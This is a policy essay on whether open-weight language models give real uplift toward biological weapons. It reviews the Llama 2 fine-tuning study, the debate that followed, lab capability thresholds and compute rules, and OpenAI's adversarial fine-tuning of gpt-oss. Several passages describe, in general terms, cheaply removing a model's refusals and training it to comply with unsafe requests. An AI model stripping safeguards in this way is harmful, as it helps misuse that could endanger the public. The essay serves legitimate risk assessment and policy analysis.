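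A passage in the paper should also have discouraged readers from taking it as a claim about existing models. Gopal and colleagues wrote that, with one notable exception, the scientific literature did not yet describe viruses particularly likely to cause a new pandemic if someone released them deliberately. By their account, even a model that perfectly explained the published science of 2023 would probably not have been enough for a catastrophe.

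### Readers after the revision

The confusion continued after the title changed. Harris's sentence about a "spicy" Llama 2 designing biological weapons appeared in December 2023, a month after the revision. In February 2024 Kapoor and Bommasani opened their paper on marginal risk by describing the study, which they called "a cautionary tale". They reported that later experiments by OpenAI and the research institute RAND had compared people using language models with people using only the internet and found no significant advantage for the models. They wrote that this was "in stark contrast to the paper's claims".

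They were right that the study lacked this comparison. But the contrast exists only if Gopal and colleagues claimed that existing models were more useful than the internet, and the revised abstract contains no such claim. Kapoor and Bommasani themselves quoted a passage in which Gopal and colleagues warn of "a future in which highly capable artificial intelligence can be abused". Results for models from 2023 and early 2024 cannot contradict a forecast about better ones. Kapoor and Bommasani acknowledged this further down the same page, where they warned against treating a low marginal risk today as proof that risks will not arise later.

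Kapoor and Bommasani treated the study more fairly in the paper they were introducing. They rated seven analyses of misuse against a six-step framework and found six of the analyses incomplete. They found no evidence of marginal risk in the work of Gopal and colleagues, but added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, just not enough by itself to show that open models increase the danger. This judgement is correct whether readers take the study to be about Llama 2 or its successors.

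RAND's and OpenAI's experiments are evidence against any claim that the models of the time gave novices a large advantage. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reports that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk, meaning one small enough to be due to chance, though not necessarily zero. Even OpenAI's study, the larger of the two, had only 100 participants. Researchers have since run controlled trials of much stronger models, including the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

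### Did policy papers misuse the research?

1a3orn mainly criticized how policy papers used studies like this one. *Propaganda or Science* proposes that evidence that open models make biological attacks more likely should show both that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere and that lack of information is a major obstacle to making a weapon. If the main difficulty is laboratory work or getting materials, even a model that taught perfectly would add little risk. 1a3orn then followed every citation about biological risk in the paper by Seger and colleagues and concluded that none met this standard.

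Some of the citations led to Anthropic. Biosecurity experts working with the company had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models, and Anthropic had published its conclusions without the data. 1a3orn accepted this as some evidence but thought it a poor basis for policy because nobody outside the company could check it. Other citations led to an earlier experiment by Soice and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Llama 2 study. The researchers had asked at most a dozen students, none with graduate training in science, to use chatbots to investigate how someone might cause a pandemic. They concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible", although they too had no comparison group using only the internet.

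Seger and colleagues cited that experiment twice. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, also cited it in a policy document, to support a statement that general-purpose AIs like ChatGPT can give step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens. This is a clear example of what 1a3orn was complaining about, because the experiment could not measure uplift but was used to support a claim about existing models, though mostly closed ones. Seger and colleagues could not have made the same mistake with the Llama 2 study, because their paper came out before it. 1a3orn added that study to the critique as a further example.

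This part of the critique holds up well. One of Seger's co-authors accepted in the discussion that it contained valid criticism of the quality of the biological research they had cited and how strongly they had conveyed the case. Several commenters who disagreed with 1a3orn on other points also accepted that the published evidence on existing models was weak.

1a3orn also accused Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded much of this work, of paying for research that would always reach the same conclusion. The evidence for this is much weaker. The foundation did fund the Llama 2 study, as its authors acknowledge. But an employee of another organisation it supported could recall the foundation requesting only one specific project, a set of case studies on standards. 1a3orn cited with approval a paper arguing that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a bioweapon, and the foundation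 had also funded the institute that employed its author. Within a few months, RAND and OpenAI had published results that did not support the alarm. The evidence fits at least as well with 1a3orn's other, innocent explanation, that researchers forgot the control group and policy writers then read too much into their results.

### Claims about the future, rules for the present

One reader pointed to the footnote in which Seger and colleagues say they are not claiming that existing models are already too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the critique should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but argued that the paper's factual claims were about models that might be indefinitely far away, while its policy proposals called for action now. Taken literally, the footnote also reduced the main recommendation to advice not to publish a model if the risks outweigh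 the benefits, which nobody would dispute.

In the same discussion, a commenter argued that "nobody serious" was warning about current systems, and complained that supporters of open source kept attacking a claim that no policy paper made. Another commenter cited the author who had said that Llama 2 harmed everyone, and added that it was very unclear which future models people in AI safety would allow anyone to publish. The first commenter accepted that this was "one serious person" saying something similar, and admitted to also being frustrated with colleagues who left it ambiguous which models they meant.

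People can predict a future danger and ask for rules now without contradicting themselves, so the charge is fair only if the proposed rules would restrict models that their supporters consider safe. Gopal and colleagues wanted developers who released the weights of frontier models to be liable for any resulting catastrophe, whoever caused it, and to carry insurance against it. Premiums would depend on what outside evaluators found. A model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure, but a developer who released weights without insurance would face severe criminal penalties. Kapoor and Bommasani described this recommendation as essentially a ban, although Gopal and colleagues did not propose one.

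As written, this rule follows the conditional warning closely, because the cost rises only as models become more dangerous. 1a3orn thought it would work as a ban in practice, and wrote that if the American government had required insurance against catastrophe for open-source software in 1995, developers would not have released 99.9% of it. The comparison is a little unfair, since an insurer in 1995 would have had no reason to fear that ordinary software would kill millions. But an insurer in 2023 had no standard test for telling a harmless model from a dangerous one, as the authors recognised, and might well have charged every developer for that uncertainty, so the proposal could easily have burdened harmless models. This is a reason to object to the policy, but it is not evidence that its authors thought Llama 2 was dangerous.

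The charge fits one passage better. Gopal and colleagues wrote that holding only the person who altered a model liable might once have been reasonable, but did not appear so "today", now that it was clear how easily people could tune large models to threaten millions of lives. This passage does use a claim about the present to support a request for action now. Their experiment had shown that people could cheaply remove a model's refusals, but not that doing so threatened millions of lives.

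### Evidence that researchers keep to themselves

Kaufman also replied, in the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*, that people who study biological risk often have evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, such as a realistic way for a non-expert to make a pandemic virus. The Llama 2 study leaves out the detailed chat logs and blanks out most of a figure for this reason. If researchers base their views partly on such material, their published arguments will look weaker than their actual reasons. Kaufman admitted that this creates a serious problem, because outsiders cannot correct a researcher who has misunderstood a secret example.

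1a3orn agreed that the problem was real but thought it should make researchers more careful in public. 1a3orn argued that an organisation that wants a law based on secret information should state what would prove it wrong, pay trusted opponents to examine its work, and explain its whole model of the risk before proposing any policy. Kaufman liked these suggestions but did not think secrecy was unusual in security matters, since laws on spying and nuclear secrets often rest on information the public never sees.

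1a3orn has the stronger argument about the Llama 2 study. Secrecy can explain why the team did not publish the chat logs, but not why the study lacked a control group, since the team could have reported how many items each group found without revealing the items. One of the authors noted that the team might still be able to run a web-only group afterwards, because the paper had left out most of the details.

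### Irreversible releases and lasting rules

Defenders also argued that warnings about open weights have to come early because nobody can take the weights back once they are published. Somebody has to decide before release, while the evidence is still poor, because by the time a trial shows clear uplift from an open-weight model, people will already have downloaded it. One commenter added that nobody yet knew which future systems would be safe to publish, and that researchers should find out before models spread irreversibly.

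1a3orn answered that regulations are also hard to reverse. 1a3orn wrote that rules would be much less worrying if they relaxed as tests showed larger models to be harmless, but that regulators rarely loosen their limits and some campaigners wanted to tighten them over time. Both sides feared a mistake that would be hard to undo. Neither fear had much to do with Llama 2, because it was already public.

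Scott Alexander gives a more recent reply to the argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, where he explains why he would wait for the first serious incident. He would make an exception for a danger where waiting meant acting too late, but he does not think biological terrorism is one. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack will probably come first. He thinks the strongest objection is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two points. Another difficulty is that the model that made the first attack possible will already be public by then, and a ban can only stop later releases.

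Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which is a good reason to test the model thoroughly first. But irreversibility doesn't determine which test results should stop a release. Gopal and colleagues suggested defining a catastrophe by deaths and economic damage, with COVID-19 as a yardstick, but did not say which capabilities would put a model over the danger threshold they expected future models to cross.

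## Which capability levels did the warnings and the proposed rules name?

Seger and colleagues came closer than Gopal and colleagues to saying which capabilities would make release too dangerous. They wrote that a developer may need to keep a model closed if it can "materially assist" the development of biological or chemical weapons, enable successful cyberattacks on critical national infrastructure, or help people manipulate others very effectively. AI companies have since set more detailed thresholds for their own models, while several lawmakers have relied on the amount of computing used in training.

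### What counts as material assistance

"Materially assist" is hard to test on its own because it also describes the help a good textbook gives a virology student. Seger and colleagues did not say how much help is material, who has to receive it or what other tools that person would have.

A footnote says that the paper is mainly about models at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a category Anthropic had just defined. A model qualified if it showed low-level autonomous abilities, or if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a baseline without language models. ASL-3 is therefore the fairest standard for judging the paper's warning.

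Seger and colleagues left developers to decide whether to release a model, with governments overseeing them where the stakes were high enough. Before release, a risk assessment would include testers trying to fine-tune the model for misuse. The developer should hold the model back if the assessment finds significant threats that outweigh the benefits. Taken literally, this rule requires proof of danger before a model is held back. Seger and colleagues also expected some models to become safe to publish later, as society's defences improved.

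### Anthropic's ASL-3

In later versions of Anthropic's policy, "ASL-3" refers to a set of safeguards, and the capability that triggers them is called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People often use "ASL-3" for both. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines CBRN-3 as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) make or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

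Anthropic's staff test a version of the model without its refusals, and give it the fine-tuning, tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could have. They also estimate how much better the model might do by the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the company has shown that the model is far enough below the threshold. If the company has not shown this, it treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold. A model can therefore trigger ASL-3 without proof that it is dangerous, and Anthropic expected that this might be the case for a substantial period.

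Under the policy, ASL-3 safeguards have to withstand testers who try to get dangerous help out of the system. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it may be "difficult or impossible" to pass these tests if the weights are public, because fine-tuning removes safeguards easily. A company that followed this policy could therefore hardly ever publish the weights of a model that had reached CBRN-3.

The 2025 policy set no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic listed the ability to automate sophisticated, destructive attacks as something to investigate, and said stronger safeguards might be unnecessary because defenders could use the same abilities.

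### OpenAI's "High" levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now uses two levels, High and Critical. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too. Older reports also mention a "medium" level, which OpenAI's o1-preview reached because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats.

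METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the biological definition in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is measured against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

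An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. OpenAI has also acted when it was unsure whether a model had reached a level, although the definitions describe what a model can do and so seem to require proof. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Its models' score on a set of practice hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. In 2026, after assessing earlier models at High in cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a new one had reached Critical.

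### Weapons research and AI research

The companies' higher levels concern models that help experts or replace them. In biology, OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also covers a model that could make a regulated or novel biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's equivalent in 2025, CBRN-4, covered models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

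Anthropic also had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. The company again had to rule out both capabilities, and could do so by showing that the model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The same two officials made the decision.

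Judging whether a model had reached a capability threshold became difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that such decisions required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy that defined the threshold.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a much higher threshold for AI research. The threshold is reached when models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or when AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons now covers a model that could stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists on a well-funded team building something as damaging as COVID-19.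 Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, ideally with outside bodies judging whether it is good enough.

A claim that a model has "reached Anthropic's threshold" therefore needs to include the date of the definition used. Testing a 2023 warning against a definition that the company wrote in 2026 would be unfair to both sides.

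| Threshold | What the model can do | Evidence | Who decides | When the rule applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seger and colleagues, 2023 | Materially assist weapons development or enable attacks on critical infrastructure | Risk assessment, including fine-tuning for misuse | Developers, with government oversight | Assessment finds threats that outweigh the benefits |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3, 2025 | Significantly help people with basic training make and deploy CBRN weapons | Tests without refusals, using a realistic attacker's tools | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company cannot show that the model is well below the level |
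| OpenAI, High, biology | Enable novices to create known threats, compared with 2021 tools | Capability tests and expert judgement | OpenAI's leadership, with internal advice | Model reaches the level, or OpenAI chooses to be cautious |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably defended targets, or the finding and use of important flaws | Capability tests and expert judgement | OpenAI's leadership, with internal advice | Model reaches the level, or OpenAI chooses to be cautious |
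| Anthropic, AI R&D-4, 2025 | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Software tasks of two to eight hours, then fuller tests | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company cannot show that the model is well below the level |

### One model under two standards

Claude Opus 4 shows how much the burden of proof matters. Anthropic released it in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, without having determined whether the model needed them. According to the opening of the announcement, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, the company could not rule out the risk for Opus 4, though it could for every earlier model and for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same release.

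If Anthropic had wanted to publish the weights of Opus 4, a literal reading of the rule by Seger and colleagues would have allowed it, because nobody had determined that the model posed a significant threat. On the same evidence, publication would probably have violated Anthropic's own policy. The company had to treat the model as dangerous until it could show otherwise, and publishing the weights would probably have made the safeguards impossible to maintain. Seger and colleagues might well have objected to the literal reading, since they wanted especially thorough assessments before any irreversible release.

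The cautious rule makes more sense for open weights than for closed models. With a closed model, the developer can change its safeguards later. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if further study showed they were unnecessary. A developer that publishes weights can't take them back if it later learns the model is dangerous. But the cautious rule also produces more false alarms, and these will become more common as models improve and tests get harder to interpret.

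### Different baselines, different harms

Two developers could also agree on what a model can do but disagree on whether it crosses a risk threshold. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. According to METR, Meta considers how far the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. If a new open-weight model helped novices a great deal, but no more than one that people downloaded a year ago, it could count as High under OpenAI's definition. It would probably pass under Meta's, because it would enable nothing that was not already possible.

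The advantage of OpenAI's fixed baseline is that a series of small increases will eventually exceed the threshold. Meta's question is closer to marginal risk, which is arguably what matters when deciding on a single release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Meta published its Llama 4 models without any public assessment under its own framework, so outsiders could not check how it had applied the test.

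The thresholds also cover different amounts of harm. A "known chemical threat" might kill a handful of people, and Anthropic's 2025 definition of CBRN-3 did not mention scale. The 2026 version adds that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy of Magic, a smaller AI company, is closer to the warnings of a pandemic. It describes a model that a non-expert could use to synthesise "a viable pandemic agent". A model could meet OpenAI's High level in biology and still be unable to cause the tens of thousands of deaths that Seger and colleagues had in mind.

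### Thresholds based on training compute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers had to tell the government about models that took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

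California's 2024 bill SB 1047 also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

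The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer has to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights, which the law allows.

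Lawmakers like compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, without running sensitive experiments. But it is a weak proxy for dangerous capability. Better methods and cheaper chips let later developers get the same ability for less money. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 by September 2022. The better methods also reduced the number of operations needed, so models trained just below a fixed limit can become more capable every year.

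Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, makes the problem worse. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that it is much more efficient than training from scratch and lets Chinese companies build better models than their chip supply would normally allow. Specialised tools can also be dangerous with very little compute. Seger and colleagues mention researchers who showed that ordinary drug-discovery software could design chemical weapons.

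Compute works better as a signal to run tests. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic planned a full assessment whenever a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had fully tested. Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms. Anthropic planned another full assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques, because these can make a model more capable without a large new training run.

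### Which open-weight models passed the figures

Most developers do not publish their training compute, but anyone can estimate it from a model's size and the amount of training text if the developer discloses both. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation includes only those. The estimates below apply this rule to developers' published figures.

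| Open-weight model | Parameters in use per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 0.08 × 10^25 |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 0.33 × 10^25 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 0.48 × 10^25 |
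| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 0.30 × 10^25 |

By the end of 2025, at least two open-weight models had passed the European threshold: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Outside estimates put Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok 2 above it too, but neither company disclosed enough for a reliable calculation. No open-weight model is known to have passed 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B, which has the highest published figure, used a little over a third of that.

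Ranking models by training compute gives a quite different order from ranking them by ability. DeepSeek built its R1 model on DeepSeek-V3 with relatively little further training, so R1 remained well below 10^25 operations. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 51.1% for Llama 3.1 405B, which had used more than ten times as much compute. Despite R1's higher score, the European presumption would apply only to the Llama model unless the Commission added R1.

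### Harris's pause and the NTIA's monitoring

In December 2023, Harris called for a pause on all new releases of open weights, without waiting for a model to reach a dangerous level. The pause would last until developers met a list of requirements and made safeguards so durable that removing them was not significantly cheaper than training a similar model. Seger and colleagues estimated that Llama 2 70B cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, and Gopal and colleagues had removed its refusals for about $200. Llama 2 would therefore have missed Harris's standard by a factor of roughly 10,000. No developer knew how to close a gap that large, so the pause could have lasted indefinitely, even for models with no dangerous abilities.

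Harris also wanted developers to register and license their more powerful models, open or closed, including those already released. He suggested that a model should qualify if it met any one of several criteria, including 10^26 training operations, more than 10 billion parameters or a training cost above $100,000. The cost criterion makes the compute criterion almost irrelevant, because a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost around $200 million to $400 million at the prices Seger and colleagues used for Llama 2.

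GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, well under Harris's limit on size. But even the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, would have needed a licence because it cost roughly $180,000 to $370,000 to train, based on the computing time Meta reported. Harris offered these limits as examples that a standards body could adjust, and he proposed licensing such models, not banning them. Still, his examples show that he wanted rules for models that few people considered capable of a catastrophe. Critics who say that the warnings led to demands for restrictions on harmless models are right about his proposal.

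Biden's executive order had asked for a report on open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published it in July 2024. The NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were needed or that they would never be needed. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, develop thresholds for action and be ready to restrict access to the weights of later models if the evidence justified it. This approach fits a conditional warning much better than Harris's pause does, but it depends on someone setting the thresholds.

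### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

The argument became urgent again in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from technology companies, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

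The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is more demanding than proof of a dangerous capability, since it seems to require that the harm has already happened. They did not say what would make a restriction timely rather than premature.

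Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He doubted that wide access would favour defenders in biology, where an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while vaccines and other defences take years.

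Some critics thought Anthropic was protecting its business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* names David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, as one of them. Amodei's position is consistent with the conditional warnings, because a model that passed the tests could still be published. But a testing requirement can effectively ban the most capable open models. If a government adopted a standard like Anthropic's ASL-3, a model over the biological threshold would probably fail it as soon as its weights were public, for the reason in Anthropic's footnote. Amodei hopes new training methods can make open weights safer, and he wants tests to determine whether they do.

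Neither his phrase "sufficiently capable" nor the signatories' "premature" specifies a level of capability. The American government had not settled on one either. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) that August, senators asked the administration what public process and standards it used to decide that a model was dangerous enough to restrict. A year earlier, Özcan and colleagues had pointed out that one company can publish a model after minimal testing even if another company would consider that model too dangerous to release.

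## Did the open-weight models of 2025 reach the biological thresholds?

The open-weight models that OpenAI compared in August 2025 probably did not reach the biological thresholds, though the margin was small. This is less certain for later releases. By mid-2026 the best open-weight models seem to have overtaken Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the company's biological threshold, CBRN-3. CBRN-3 and OpenAI's High level in biology both concern substantial help to people without specialist training. The main trials that measure such help used closed models, so the evidence on open-weight models is mostly indirect.

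### Three closed models as reference points

Early in 2025 Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7, then its latest model, did not need ASL-3 safeguards. It prepared them anyway because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It first used them for Opus 4 that May, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic explained that its policy let it apply stricter safeguards without being sure they were necessary, and that starting early gave it time to test and improve them.

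Anthropic had some reason for concern. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the company's own trials had found that Claude gave novices notable uplift in acquiring bioweapons, and this contributed to the decision. They add that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants.

OpenAI judged that o3, which it released in April 2025, was below its High threshold in biology. In July it treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High, though it had not shown that the system reached that level. If an open-weight model matched Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent, that would therefore mean only that nobody could rule out the danger any longer.

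### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

The most direct evidence about an open-weight model comes from its developer. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could and then tested it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

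The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained it to answer biology questions from public and private collections using a web browser. In early tests, the model was furthest behind human experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team made extra training material for that skill. Assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice would have, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what a novice could get.

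They compared the altered model with a version of o3 that did not refuse, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI's four tests gave these results:

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against the other open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
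| Practical know-how, multiple choice | Better by one point | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting procedures that are not online | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The altered model did better than human experts on the long written answers, where experts score about 20%. Despite the extra training, it did not reach the expert standard of 54% for finding errors in procedures. On four tests that SecureBio ran itself, the altered model performed on average about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

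OpenAI concluded that even the altered model was below o3 overall, and therefore below High. It also concluded that publishing gpt-oss would at most slightly increase the biological abilities people could already get from open-weight models.

The second conclusion is better supported. The team did not fine-tune the DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. If so, gpt-oss added even less than the comparison suggests. But for the same reason, the study cannot show that those models would stay below High if a determined attacker fine-tuned them.

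The first conclusion depends on o3 being safely below the threshold. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, described o3 as close to High and said it had beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests. OpenAI treated its next major agent as High only three months after releasing o3. The 2025 essay that estimated 100,000 deaths also left open whether o3 had already crossed such a threshold. There would be much the same doubt about a model roughly as good as o3.

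Outsiders also cannot check what OpenAI's threshold for High is. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert standards a model would have to beat to count as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not say what they were. It said it decided by weighing test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. METR considered this one of its six most urgent recommendations, and the only one of the six that OpenAI had not fully carried out. Overall, OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations.

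METR's review was narrow by design. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It also did not consider actors with more resources than the attacker the study assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights for anyone to adapt.

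It is also unclear how much biology an attacker could teach gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halved several collections of biological text. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full collections. This suggests that an attacker would gain little by training the model on the missing text, but Wallace and colleagues did not test this, and they list it as a possible way to make the model more capable.

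OpenAI also warned that if AI kept improving at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold, and that a series of releases could get there without any single one making a large difference. It was thus releasing a model it considered safe while warning about later ones, much as Seger and colleagues had warned about future models two years earlier.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

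SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025, and companies now often cite it in their safety reports. It measures how well a model can troubleshoot complicated virology experiments. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, many questions include images and rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up in a laboratory and seldom write down. The answers are not supposed to be available online. Each question lists several statements, and a model has to identify all the correct ones, so guessing rarely works.

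Expert virologists average 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. In the test's first results, o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to their expertise. OpenAI still judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biological capability, so in its view a model can outscore nearly all the experts on this test without reaching that threshold.

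That is a reasonable position, because the test grades a model's answers to well-formed questions. A novice would have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the advice by hand. A high score shows that a model has useful knowledge but leaves open how much a novice could do with it. A low score is more informative, because a model that cannot answer such questions is unlikely to guide anyone through the work.

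Since gpt-oss cannot process images, OpenAI used only the 101 questions that do not need them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts experts' average on the text questions at 21.1%, about the same as on the whole test.

VCT was one of the four SecureBio tests in the gpt-oss study. OpenAI's comparison with R1-0528 uses the average of all four, on which the DeepSeek model with a browser scored only a few points below o3. The average doesn't show R1-0528's score on VCT, but o3 beat the experts on that test by so much that R1-0528 probably beat them too. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so the study's only results for them come from OpenAI's own tests, where Kimi K2 matched the altered gpt-oss on practical know-how.

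Meta also used VCT to compare open-weight models. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a small coding model against three popular open-weight models from 2025: gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In biology and chemistry the new model consistently did no better than the others, so Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to increase the risk of a catastrophe.

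This test measures marginal risk, so it would give the same result even if all four models were dangerous. Meta also assumed an attacker who is not an expert in developing language models, and so did no malicious fine-tuning. That assumption is hard to defend for open weights, because an attacker without those skills can download a version that somebody else has already altered. Meta acknowledged that testing with fine-tuning was valuable and planned to explore it.

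Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) was more cautious that July. It could not rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in its "yellow zone", the middle of three risk levels, for biological and chemical risks. Like Anthropic's statement about Opus 4, this leaves the risk possible but unconfirmed.

### Trials with novices

The thresholds are about what people can do with a model's help, so the best evidence comes from trials that compare novices with and without AI. Two large trials appeared in February 2026, one done in a laboratory and the other on computers. Their results look very different.

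For the laboratory trial, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models were closed, but their developers' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) were off.

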